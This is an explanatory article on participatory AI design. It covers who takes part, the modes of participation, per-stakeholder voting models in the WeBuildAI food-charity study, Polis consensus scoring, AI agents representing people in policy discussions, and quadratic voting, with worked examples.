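# Participatory AI Design: How Stakeholders and Communities Help Set the Behaviour of AI Systems

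## What does it mean to let affected people shape an AI system?

Participatory AI design means giving people outside a development team a say in how an AI system behaves. These people may be users, members of a minority that its outputs describe, workers whose jobs it changes or randomly selected citizens. Their involvement can range from giving a few ratings to controlling the whole project. The practice grew out of design methods that researchers and trade unions developed in Scandinavia in the 1970s, and interest in it has increased as companies have released chatbots used around the world.

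Suppose the parents of a deaf baby ask a chatbot whether their child is disabled. It could explain hearing loss as a medical condition and move on to cochlear implants. It could explain that many Deaf people (the capital marks a cultural identity) regard themselves as a linguistic minority and reject the label "disabled". Or it could explain both views and ask what the parents want to know. All three answers could be accurate, so fact-checking can't determine which is best. Staff at the company that makes the chatbot, or the raters it pays to judge answers, usually make that choice, and few of them are likely to be deaf.

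Value alignment means making an AI system behave according to chosen human values, norms or goals. The definition does not specify who chooses them, and people might contribute preferences, norms or values. A preference is one person's leaning between options. For instance, a Deaf reader may prefer a linguistic account of deafness to a medical one. A norm is a shared expectation about how a person or an AI system ought to behave in a situation, such as that a chatbot should not call deafness a defect. Values are the more general principles people use to defend norms, such as dignity or honesty. Two people may both prefer an answer that gives both accounts, one because she values candour and the other because he wants to avoid a quarrel, and then disagree about the next question. A record of their preferences would show that they agreed but not why. This is why there is interest in norm elicitation,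 meaning procedures for finding out which norms people hold, including ones they have not yet put into words.

### Users, stakeholders, communities and the public

The parents in the example are users. A stakeholder is anyone who uses, runs or is affected by a system, including the baby, the clinic's audiologist and the company. Deaf signers are a community, meaning people who share an identity, place or circumstances. The public is everyone, and most of them have never thought about the question. According to *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), the word "stakeholder" comes from organisational science and "participant" from design, and work on participatory AI often focuses more on how people take part than on who they are.

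The choice of group matters. A random sample of a thousand citizens, for example, would contain a handful of Deaf signers at most. In *Participatory AI?*, Young (2025) argues for starting with the people a system is most likely to harm. She concedes that they do not represent everyone, but expects their input to yield specific changes that protect others too. For a company with customers in many countries, even "the public" is ambiguous, and *Going public* (2023) raises the question of which public a commercial AI lab means when it invites participation.

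### Where outsiders could have a say

A language model acquires its manner of answering in stages. Developers first train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they then show raters pairs of answers and ask which is better. From those choices a second model learns to give every answer a score $r$, fitted so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

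$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Further training pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. If 60 per cent of raters prefer the medical answer to the linguistic one, the two scores differ by about 0.4, and training favours the medical answer for everybody. The scores don't record whether the raters who disagreed were deaf.

Developers also steer a model's behaviour with a written list of rules, called a ruleset. They may give raters the rules as guidelines, or place them before every conversation as instructions that the user does not see. Constitutional AI, a method that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022, uses a ruleset called a constitution in training. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft using a written principle and rewrites it, and the developers train it on the rewrites. The model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and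 its choices replace many of those made by human raters. Whoever writes the constitution has influence that would otherwise be spread across thousands of individual ratings.

Outsiders could in principle take part at any stage, from the decision to build a system to its daily operation. In *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, Magana Arango and Shilton collected 95 projects from around the world and mapped the 57 with detailed descriptions to these stages. The table's examples come from their review, and several involve systems simpler than chatbots.

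| Point of entry | What someone decides there | A case of outsiders taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether to build the system, and for what | Indigenous participants supplied stories and counter-narratives to a project on Indigenous AI |
| Data | What the model learns from | Communities gathered data for machine translation of African languages |
| Rules | Which behaviour is acceptable | Communities discussed the values a language model should follow, in the STELA study |
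| Training | Which outputs count as correct | First responders labelled social media posts about Hurricane Dorian |
| Evaluation | What counts as a failure | Invited participants at the 2023 Defcon security conference tried to provoke errors in language models |
| Deployment | Where the system runs and who may change it | Wikipedia communities worked with engineers to adapt automated moderation tools |

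Communities can influence some parts of an AI system more than others. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) note that training a foundation model, the large general-purpose kind behind chatbots, can cost more than a billion dollars, and they conclude that no community process can realistically overcome that barrier. They look instead to systems that developers build on top of such models. For example, a Deaf association could help write the rules for a hospital's chatbot or test its answers, but it could hardly change what text about deafness was used to train the underlying model.

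### Four traditions behind the methods

The methods come from older traditions that disagree about what participation should involve. Participatory design began with union worries that computers would replace skilled work or make it less skilled. According to Elmqvist and colleagues, the researchers who joined the unions wanted technology to be a tool that workers controlled. Their central principle was mutual learning, in which designers study how people work, workers learn what the technology could do, and they try out alternatives together. They also keep conflicts of interest in view, because the workers have bosses. Young thinks the method has since drifted towards improving products for their users, which leaves people little chance to question the product itself.

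Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman introduced in the 1990s, requires designers to also account for the values of indirect stakeholders, such as a baby affected by a system it will never use. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports the objection that this makes the scope of participatory design too broad to manage.

Social choice theory is the mathematics of turning many preferences into one decision. People rank a set of options, and a formula, called the aggregation rule, combines the rankings. Thousands of people can take part at low cost, but the outcome can depend on the rule. For example, call the medical answer M, the linguistic one L and the one with both views B, and suppose three voters rank them M-L-B, L-B-M and B-M-L. Then M beats L, L beats B, and B beats M, each by two votes to one, so no option beats both of the others. Kenneth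 Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule that always produces a consistent group ranking can meet all three of these conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, it orders any two options only by how people rank those two, and it keeps any one person from dictating the result.

A more practical complaint is that technical experts often fix the list of options in advance, as *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) points out. Participants then can't use a ranking to ask for something that isn't on the list. Even if Deaf participants dislike all three answers, the ranking will still select one of them.

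Deliberative theory arose partly in reaction to adding up opinions in this way. Its advocates object that polling treats opinions as finished. In deliberation, people give reasons, hear others and may revise their views. This typically happens in small groups, often a random sample of the population, with experts on hand. One developer interviewed by Delgado and colleagues, who had worked on a system to allocate resources, likened modelling people's values to "trying to hit a moving target". By the end of a series of paired comparisons, many participants held priorities very different from those they had started with. Someone who at first wanted resources close to home might begin to weigh poverty rates.

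Deliberation also has drawbacks. Young cites forums that Meta ran with Stanford University, in which thousands of people discussed questions such as whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots. She admires the scale but finds that such events often produce advice too abstract to guide design, and she fears that the opinions of people with little at stake dilute the concerns of those most affected.

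### From consulting to owning

Two projects can both call themselves participatory while one hands out a questionnaire and the other hands over the decision. To tell them apart, Delgado and colleagues drew on nine traditions, including these four, and derived a scale with four modes of participation. Applied to the chatbot and the deaf child, the modes look like this:

- **Consult:** Deaf people rank answers that the company has written.
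- **Include:** They discuss the company's answers and weigh the reasons for each, though the list stays as it is.
- **Collaborate:** They draft candidate answers or rules together with the developers.
- **Own:** They settle how the process runs as well as what comes out of it, and may decide that no chatbot should field such questions.

The scale draws partly on the planner Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which runs from manipulation to citizen control. Delgado and colleagues use the scale's modes to describe a project on four questions: why participation is wanted, what is open to decision, who takes part and in what form. They do not claim that every project should reach the top. A project may score high on one question and low on another.

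Developers also have different reasons for inviting people to take part. Some think that those who live with a system are entitled to a say in it. Others expect participation to improve the product. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) cites studies in fields such as logistics and clinical decision support which suggest that frontline users can improve a system's performance and spot risks that developers miss. A company that only wants a better product has no reason to go beyond consulting people once it has the information it wanted.

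To see what developers do in practice, Delgado and colleagues searched computing and AI conferences for papers that described designing an AI system with participatory methods. They found 80, and two of the researchers coded each one against the framework. They also invited 23 of the papers' authors to interviews, and 12 accepted.

Most of the 80 projects consulted participants. In 68, the team elicited preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and 57 of those teams met their participants only once. All 80 projects let people influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model itself, for example by choosing its features or the threshold at which it makes a decision. Eight projects, not necessarily the same ones, wanted participants to help shape the system's scope and purpose. Project leaders picked the participants in 74 cases.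 Three projects kept community members involved from beginning to end, and none invited participants to deliberate early on about how the participation should work.

The interviews suggest that participation was limited by institutional constraints and seldom by a lack of ambition. Researchers in companies described targets set by management, and academics described funding cycles and semesters too short for building trust. "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," one of them said, adding that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree because a token exercise can crowd out a serious one, and there is a separate literature on the charge that participation is for show. Many teams saved time by using proxies for participants. One educational project had teachers play the part of children, and other teams trained models to vote as their participants would.

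"Mostly consultative" summarises several counts, some of which partly reflect how the researchers chose the papers. For example, no project let participants reject AI, but a project that dropped AI would not have appeared among papers about designing AI systems. The search also left out journals on human-computer interaction and reports from outside academia, where community-run work may be more common. The 80 systems included robots, recommenders and prediction tools, so the figures are weak evidence about chatbots in particular.

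### Have later reviews found a change?

No later review has repeated the count on a comparable set of projects, though *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026) comes fairly close. It examined 26 papers from 2019 to 2025 that combine participation, AI design and social justice, a selection that should favour power-sharing. Yet the most common relationship between researchers and participants was an exchange of information, found in ten papers, while five practised or advocated a partnership with shared power. Many of the 26 papers are theoretical, so these counts partly reflect recommendations rather than practice. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) applied the four modes to 59 papers that use imagined futures to study computing, and placed 21 under consulting and 17 under collaborating. Collaboration is more common in this set, but writing a scenario together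 does not commit anyone to building anything.

Other recent assessments add little new quantitative evidence. *The urban right to AI* (2026) draws on earlier literature to describe participatory AI as often a short consultation held after the goals are set. A guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, *stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, cites a "recent review" of 80 initiatives that is apparently the 2023 study again. The post also draws on fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, where the writer repeatedly encountered the question of who governs a system after its design phase. It argues that control often returns to whoever built or commissioned the system.

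*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), an atlas of 131 projects, is the one collection that seems to point the other way. It lists 39 community-led projects and only six public consultations. But it includes only projects with documented ways for participants to influence decisions, which excludes much of what the 2023 study counted as consulting, and Mushkani warns against treating the totals as representative of the whole field. The atlas is more informative about the stages at which participants had influence. They helped formulate the problem in 85 projects, took part in evaluation in 57, helped train the model in 16, and helped develop it in nine.

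## How can a model vote on a stakeholder's behalf?

Researchers can train a small model of each participant's judgement and have those models vote whenever a decision comes up. This differs from chatbot ratings, where researchers fit one set of scores to everybody's choices. Participants answer questions for a few hours, and their models can then vote thousands of times. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues tried this over a year with a food charity in Pittsburgh (*WeBuildAI*, 2019).

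The charity, 412 Food Rescue, passes on food that shops and canteens would otherwise throw away. When a donor calls, a dispatcher on the staff picks a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations and often picked whichever recipient was convenient. A fifth of the recipient organisations got 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to lighten the dispatchers' work and spread the food more fairly. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poor neighbourhoods could mean longer drives for the volunteers, and the staff were unsure how to balance the two.

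The researchers recruited 23 participants from four groups of stakeholders: all three charity employees who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. They reached the last three groups by emailing the charity's contacts, and they counted a couple who took part together as one participant. Fifteen of the participants completed every session. All but one were white.

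The clients who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that clients generally don't know how the food reaches a pantry, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead, so the algorithm reflected the clients' interests indirectly.

### One model for each person

Every participant judged recipients by the same eight factors: travel time, number of clients, the neighbourhood's access to fresh food, its median income, its poverty rate, time since the last donation, number of recent donations and type of food. In the first session, the participant saw 40 to 50 random pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get the donation. For example, one recipient might be ten minutes away in a comfortable suburb, and the other forty minutes away in a district where half the residents are poor.

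From these choices the researchers fitted a list of weights $\beta_i$ for each participant $i$, with one weight for each factor. A recipient $x$ then has a score, or utility, of $\beta_i^\top x$, which is its value on each factor multiplied by the weight and added up. The score stands for how much good the participant thinks the donation would do there, and has nothing to do with personal benefit. Because people are not perfectly consistent, the model treats each choice as partly random:

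$$P_i(x \succ y) = \Phi\big(\beta_i^\top x - \beta_i^\top y\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If one recipient scores 1 higher than another, the model predicts that the participant will choose the higher-scoring one 84 per cent of the time. The formula is similar to the one for chatbot ratings.

In the second session participants wrote down their rules by giving points to different levels of each factor, then tried the rules on a few pairs and adjusted them. Thirteen then chose to answer another 50 to 100 pairs so the researchers could retrain their learned models. In the third session each of the 15 remaining participants compared their learned model with their written rules, without being told which was which. Ten chose the learned model and five chose the rules.

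The researchers also tested how well each person's learned model and written rules predicted their answers on 50 new pairs. Complete results exist for 14 people. The individual accuracy figures in *WeBuildAI* average 83 per cent for the learned models and 78 per cent for the written rules, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Half of the learned models reached 90 per cent or more, but the worst scored 56. The written rules were more accurate for three people. Lee and colleagues don't claim that either method is more accurate in general, because the sample is small and many participants had updated the learned model last.

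Some participants chose between the models for reasons other than accuracy. The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his written rules, although they predicted 76 per cent of his answers and the learned model predicted 90 per cent. He thought policy should follow from principles and distrusted his own case-by-case choices. A member of the charity's staff wrote rules that favoured poorer areas, but she gave more weight to travel time when choosing between pairs, because the pairs reminded her of real deliveries. She decided that the priorities behind her choices mattered more in practice. The two procedures drew different views from the same person, so a model of someone's values partly reflects how the researchers asked about them.

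### Dividing the votes

Lee and colleagues asked participants whether every group should have an equal say, and all but one said no. On average they gave the charity's staff 46 per cent of the voting power, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Thirteen of the 15 gave the staff the largest share, because the staff run the service and know every part of it. Fourteen, including the donors, put donors last or joint last.

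The participants helped decide how to share voting power, and they gave nearly half of it to the organisation that already held the power. The researchers divided each group's share equally among its members, so each of the three staff members had about 15 votes in every 100, and each of the eight people from recipient organisations had about three.

When a donation arrives, every model ranks all the eligible recipients. The researchers combine the rankings with a Borda count, in which the top option of $m$ gets $m-1$ points, the next gets $m-2$ and the last gets none. If group $g$ has weight $w_g$ and ranks option $x$ in place $k_g(x)$, the total is

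$$S(x) = \sum_g w_g\,\big(m - k_g(x)\big)$$

In an invented example, each group votes as a block to rank three recipients, A, B and C. First place is worth 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0.

| Group | Ranking | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A, B, C | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Recipients | B, C, A | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Volunteers | C, B, A | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Donors | A, C, B | 0.1 | 0.1 |

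With the first set of weights, B gets 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.2 points. A gets 1.0 and C gets 0.8, so B wins. Only the recipients rank B first, but the staff and volunteers both rank it second. With the second set of weights, A gets 1.4, B 1.1 and C 0.5, so A wins, although nobody has changed their ranking. If the donors' weight stays at 0.1 and the recipients and volunteers split what is left after the staff's share three to two, A overtakes B once the staff's weight passes about 0.48.

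Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count because it is easy to explain and because some of them had proved that it is robust to errors in predicted rankings. This matters when the models get about one choice in six wrong. Other rules would count the same rankings differently, and some methods favour options with support in every opinion group.

A dispatcher receives the result as a list of twelve recommendations, each with its Borda score and its average rank in each stakeholder group, and still makes the final decision. Almost all the participants approved of leaving the decision to a dispatcher, because a dispatcher may know things the data leave out, such as which organisation likes peaches and bakes pies with them. Seeing other groups' models also changed some opinions. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, and found that many did not. One volunteer trusted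 the charity less after learning that the staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, though she still thought the algorithm was fair.

### A test on past donations

To see how the algorithm would allocate food, the researchers ran all 23 models on 1,760 donations that the charity received between March and August 2018. They compared the algorithm's choices with those the dispatchers made and with a random draw. The Gini index in the table measures inequality from 0, when every organisation gets the same number of donations, to 100, when one gets them all.

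| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In simulation, the algorithm therefore sent more food to poorer areas without lengthening the typical drive. Lee and colleagues describe live use as their next step. The simulation accounted for opening hours and the types of food each organisation accepted, but it could not show whether recipients would have taken the extra donations or volunteers would have signed up to drive them.

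The improvement is also hard to attribute to participation. A random draw spread the donations even more equally, with a Gini index of 32, and the researchers did not test an algorithm that a programmer had written alone with instructions to favour poorer areas. In the simulation, the participants' models produced the kind of allocation the charity had hoped for, but a simpler process might have done the same.

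### From self-driving cars to food parcels

Two members of the team had already used the method on a much larger scale. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) builds on a suggestion by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and his colleagues that models of people's moral values could vote. It applies the idea to a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and which must hit one group of people or another. The data were 18 million choices made by about 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom such a car should spare.

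The method has four steps. The researchers collect choices between pairs of outcomes, fit a set of weights for each voter, average the weights of all $N$ voters,

$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i$$

and have the car pick the outcome with the highest score under the average weights. They average in advance because a car has no time to consult a million models. They also proved that, once the weights have been averaged, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. Any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for rising in the rankings will accept the option with the highest score. Averaging has already placed every option on a single scale, so the cycles that trouble ordinary votes cannot arise.

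That guarantee does not apply to the food charity, where the models stay separate. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, half the voters rank five options X-U-V-Y-W and half rank them Y-W-X-U-V. X wins the Borda count with 6 points to Y's 5. If U and V drop out, Y beats X by 3 points to 2, although no voter has changed their mind about X and Y. In Pittsburgh the list of eligible recipients changes with opening hours, so one pantry closing early could in principle change the order of two others.

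On 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model's choice matched an estimated vote of the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. These figures compare two calculations, not the system's choices with those the visitors themselves would make, which the researchers had no way to check. Visitors had made only about 14 choices each. In a separate test on artificial voters, the right winner was identified 84 per cent of the time with 30 choices per voter and 92 per cent with 100.

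Noothigattu and colleagues concede that the website's visitors may have answered carelessly. They also question its features, which include gender and profession but not the probability of harm. They present the food project as less prone to carelessness, because its voters knew the service and thought hard about their answers.

### What the choices leave out

The complaint about fixed lists of options applies to well-informed voters too. Robertson and Salehi develop it in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), using the assignment of children to schools in San Francisco. Families there rank schools, and an algorithm assigns the places. The ranking shows the order of a family's preferences, but it is a coarse and incomplete account of what the family needs. They think school assignment exposes this weakness especially clearly because the stakes are high and families have unequal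 power. They do not reject preferences altogether, but suggest, among other changes, that families could weight the factors that make a school suitable, after the community has discussed which factors to include.

WeBuildAI already does some of this. Its participants weighted factors drawn from earlier interviews with people involved in the service. But the researchers made the final selection, keeping the factors that came up most often and had reliable data. Interviewees had also mentioned how quickly an organisation could hand out food, but none of the eight factors measures that directly. The researchers also withheld the type of organisation, in case it prompted biased answers, so participants could not prioritise shelters over food pantries.

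The mathematics also limited which views the models could represent. Several participants thought medium-sized organisations should come first, which a single weight for size cannot express. The researchers tried curves that could, but kept the straight lines because the curves were slightly less accurate with so little data. Participants could also suggest in the interviews that the charity recruit more drivers or ask clients what they wanted to eat, but the algorithm could not take such ideas into account.

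A recorded view also goes out of date. Besides the shifts in participants' priorities, Delgado and colleagues report that the people available for the resource-allocation project kept changing, and the definition of the best algorithm changed with them. In Pittsburgh, eight participants left before the end, but their models were still among the 23 that voted. Lee and colleagues considered an open system in which people could join or update their models at any time.

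The approach also needs rebuilding for each new setting. Lee and colleagues used only as many factors as people could keep in mind, and say that an algorithm with hundreds of factors would need new techniques. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei also criticise participatory methods for being tied to particular contexts. They propose a general framework that treats a decision as a learning and optimisation problem with several stakeholders whose preferences may conflict.

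### Contributing a whole model

A participant who can train a model does not have to rely on a list of factors that someone else chose. For *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) contacted 236 researchers and collected 61 language models that academic labs had trained for their own purposes. They combined up to 32 of them using 14 existing methods. Some methods send each question to the most suitable model, some have the models revise one another's answers, and some merge the numbers inside the models.

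The best combinations outperformed the strongest conventional models in the comparison by up to 15 per cent across 15 benchmark tasks, including reasoning, factual knowledge and safety. They beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is more than twice the size of the 32 contributed models put together. The comparison mostly used models from around 2024, to match the age of the contributed models, so it does not show that such a system could compete with today's best.

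Only people who can already build AI can participate this way. Feng and colleagues picked the main group of 32 models by test score, which left out nearly half of the contributions, and they also chose how to combine the models. Sending each question to a single model often worked less well as the pool grew. The three most successful methods trained the models further so that they adapted to one another. It is hard to see how a contributor could fully withdraw a model that has already influenced the training of the others, although Feng and colleagues count the freedom to withdraw among the advantages of their approach.

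### Agents that argue for people

A conversation requires much less of the participant. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that each interview a person and then represent them in a written discussion with other agents. A separate model drafts a policy and revises it as the discussion goes on. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, hope such agents could let people contribute to many more discussions than they have time for, including some that depend on confidential information.

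The researchers began with simulated people and open-ended policies on how to govern swarms of AI agents. In 1,000 discussions, the agents reached agreement as early as the procedure allowed, and the simulated people were readily satisfied with the text. To bring out real disagreement, the researchers switched to dividing a fixed budget among four priorities. For privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data and personal ownership of data. The researchers had drawn up these priorities themselves, so the choices were again limited to a fixed list.

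The main experiment involved 746 people in the United States, and the team registered its hypotheses in advance. Each participant tried three procedures in random order, on topics drawn at random from six:

- **Direct discussion:** The participant debated with four AI agents playing other people.
- **Pluralistic agents:** An agent interviewed the participant and took their place in the debate.
- **Single AI:** One model interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone, also using four mock interviews.

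Participants compared the three on a ten-point scale, giving direct discussion 7.6 on average, pluralistic agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Most preferred to take part themselves. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The remaining difference in perceived fairness was not statistically significant.

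The 68 per cent figure, the agents' gain over the single AI as a share of direct discussion's gain, depends on the measure of satisfaction used. It matches a questionnaire that participants completed after each procedure, where the agents scored 0.26 standardised units higher than the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 higher. On the ten-point comparison, the gains were 0.33 and 0.57, or 58 per cent. On ratings given during the procedures, they were 0.08 and 0.20, or 40 per cent. All three measures record opinions about the process and do not show whether the final budgets reflected what people wanted.

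Even in the "direct" discussion, participants talked to machines, so nobody in the study had tried a discussion among humans. When the researchers asked participants to compare the agents with a human discussion, opinion was evenly split.

Making agents more accurate might not remove the preference for direct discussion. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, and how accurate they thought it was explained almost none of that preference. Some missed having control, and one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". Direct discussion also changed people's own budgets more, by an average of 15.4 percentage points compared with 13.9 for the agents. An agent that relies on one interview at the start will miss any change of mind that the discussion would have caused.

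Anthis and colleagues used another 5,947 discussions, again with simulated people, to find out what gives an agent influence. They measured how close the final budget came to the one its person wanted:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\big|p_k^{\text{person}} - p_k^{\text{group}}\big|$$

If a person wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settles on 25 for each priority, the similarity is 80. The researchers varied the agents' instructions at random. Agents told to write longer messages or be less cooperative had more influence. Stating preferences as numbers helped, and stating them honestly helped more than exaggerating them. Speaking later also helped, but instructions to argue more analytically made no significant difference. Of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave agents the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

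The food charity's participants set each group's share of the vote openly. When agents represent people, changing an agent's instructions or supplier can shift influence without anyone agreeing to it. People may well want that advantage, since participants in the human experiment with less cooperative agents were more favourable to being represented. Yet 80 per cent of participants were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a system. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving every agent a limited number of turns that it can use at any point, but they have not tested whether this would even out the agents' influence.

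## How do votes on other people's statements become rules?

In most of the projects described so far, participants chose between options that researchers had written. Polis, an online tool, lets participants write the options themselves. An organiser sets a topic, and participants write short statements about it and vote on one another's. Its developers began work in 2012. People have since used it to look for common ground in thousands of conversations tied to policy-making, according to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023). More recently, AI projects have used its method of scoring statements to decide which rules a chatbot should follow.

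### From votes to a map of opinion

Suppose a company uses Polis to ask how its chatbot should talk about deafness. The organisers post the first few statements, and participants add more, such as "The chatbot should explain the medical options first". Each participant sees one statement at a time and votes agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement, so a person who objects to one can only vote against it or write a new one.

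The software stores the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as 1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Few people vote on everything, so the software fills the gaps with estimates. It then draws a map on which people who voted alike sit close together, using a technique called principal component analysis. If $v_{ij}$ is participant $i$'s vote on statement $j$ and $\bar v_j$ is the average vote on that statement, the participant's position along the first axis of the map is

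$$z_i = \sum_j w_j\,(v_{ij}-\bar v_j)$$

The software chooses the weights $w_j$ that spread participants out as far as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. It finds a second axis the same way, at right angles to the first. A statement that everyone supports gets a weight of about zero, because the votes on it don't vary, while a divisive statement can get a large one. The map therefore shows how people disagree. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) present this kind of mapping in *Polis* as a way to scale up deliberation.

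The software finds opinion groups on the map using a procedure called k-means. It places several centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It tries between two and five groups and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best separated groups. It usually leaves out people who have voted on fewer than seven statements, because too little is known about their opinions.

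The Computational Democracy Project, which looks after Polis, acknowledges in *Opinion Group* that there is no one "right way" to find these groups, and that they could instead be based on people's answers to a few hand-picked statements. Either way, the members of a group vote similarly but may have nothing else in common. Deaf signers would show up as a group only if enough of them took part and they voted like each other and unlike everyone else. If a random sample included only a handful of Deaf signers, the software would probably place them in a larger group, and their objections would barely affect that group's average.

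Organisers also moderate the conversation. They can reject statements that are abusive, off topic or too similar to others, and can keep every new statement hidden until they approve it. Some moderation is necessary, since participants would otherwise waste votes on spam and duplicates. But a rejected statement cannot become a rule, however many people would have supported it.

### Scoring agreement across groups

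Counting all the votes together would let the largest group choose the rules. Polis therefore also calculates a score called group-aware consensus, which is high only when every opinion group tends to agree with a statement. The Computational Democracy Project derives it from the chance that a randomly chosen member of a group will agree. If $V_g(s)$ members of group $g$ have voted on statement $s$ and $A_g(s)$ of them agreed, the estimate is

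$$p_g(s) = \frac{A_g(s)+1}{V_g(s)+2}$$

and the score is the product of the estimates for all the groups:

$$C(s) = \prod_g p_g(s)$$

Adding 1 to the number of agree votes and 2 to the total number of votes stops a few early votes from counting too much. If three people in a group have voted and all agreed, the estimate is 4/5 rather than 1, and a group with no votes gets 1/2.

In this invented example, 80 per cent of voters belong to one group and 20 per cent to another. Statement X is that the chatbot should explain the medical options first. Statement Y is that it should mention that many Deaf people do not consider themselves disabled. The table leaves out the added 1 and 2 because they make almost no difference when there are many voters.

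| Statement | Agreement in the large group | Agreement in the small group | Agreement overall | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 30% | 82% | 0.285 |
| Y | 80% | 75% | 79% | 0.60 |

X wins by majority count, and Y wins by group-aware consensus. Multiplying the estimates gives each member of the small group more influence. If there are 1,000 voters, 760 people in the large group and 60 in the small one agree with X. Persuading one more person in the large group would raise X's score by about 0.13 per cent, compared with about 1.6 per cent for one more person in the small group, or twelve times as much. Participants discussed how much weight each group should have in the food charity's algorithm, whereas here the formula and the groups the software finds determine the weights.

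Because the groups' levels of support are multiplied together, the score depends on the number of groups. A statement with 90 per cent support in every group scores 0.81 if there are two groups and 0.59 if there are five. With a cut-off of 0.7, it would pass in the first case and fail in the second, though it is equally popular in both. Organisers could correct for this by taking the square root of the score for two groups, the fifth root for five, and so on, which gives 0.9 each time.

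Even with the correction, the grouping could still change which statement wins. Suppose statement P has 90 per cent support in one group and 60 per cent in the other, while Q has 72 per cent in both. P wins by 0.54 to 0.52. If the software splits the second group in two, and support for each statement is the same in both halves, P falls to 0.32 and Q to 0.37, so Q wins even though no one has changed a vote.

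A small group can also block a rule that protects another group. In a hypothetical vote, hearing parents make up 60 per cent of voters, Deaf signers 30 per cent and a third group 10 per cent. A proposed rule that the chatbot should never call deafness a defect has the support of 85 per cent of the parents, 98 per cent of the signers and 15 per cent of the third group. That is 82 per cent of all voters, but the rule scores only 0.12. A bland statement that the chatbot should be polite would score 0.34 with just 70 per cent support in each group. The formula gives the signers no extra weight, even though the rule is about them.

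### Letting people say how much they care

Polis counts a grudging agree vote the same as a passionate one. Quadratic voting records how strongly people feel. Each voter gets a budget of tokens, and casting $v$ votes for an option takes $v^2$ tokens, so 4 tokens give 2 votes and 100 tokens give 10. People can put extra votes behind whatever matters most to them, but each additional vote for the same option takes more tokens than the last.

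Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested this on a platform called Inclusive.AI, as part of an OpenAI programme on democratic input, and describe the work in *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*. The platform borrows from decentralised autonomous organisations, online groups whose members vote with tokens recorded on a blockchain. The experiment had 177 participants in two rounds, the first with 102 people from Global South countries, including Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria, and the second with 75 blind people living in the United States. The team's earlier report, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues' *Inclusive.AI*, gives the total as 183, with 81 in the second round.

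Participants looked at an image that OpenAI's DALL·E had generated for the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO". They discussed gender stereotypes with a chatbot and then with one another. They then divided their tokens among four proposals: keep the model as it is, use additional information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, and add specific flags or tags to requests.

The researchers tested four versions of the vote. Participants used either quadratic voting or a simpler method, and either everyone got the same number of tokens or a fifth of the participants got 80 per cent of them. Suppose 100 people share 10,000 tokens unequally, so that twenty people get 400 tokens each and the other eighty get 25. If each token is worth one vote, the twenty control 80 per cent of the votes. Under quadratic voting, if everyone backs a single option, the twenty can cast 20 votes each and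 the others 5, so each group has 400 votes in total.

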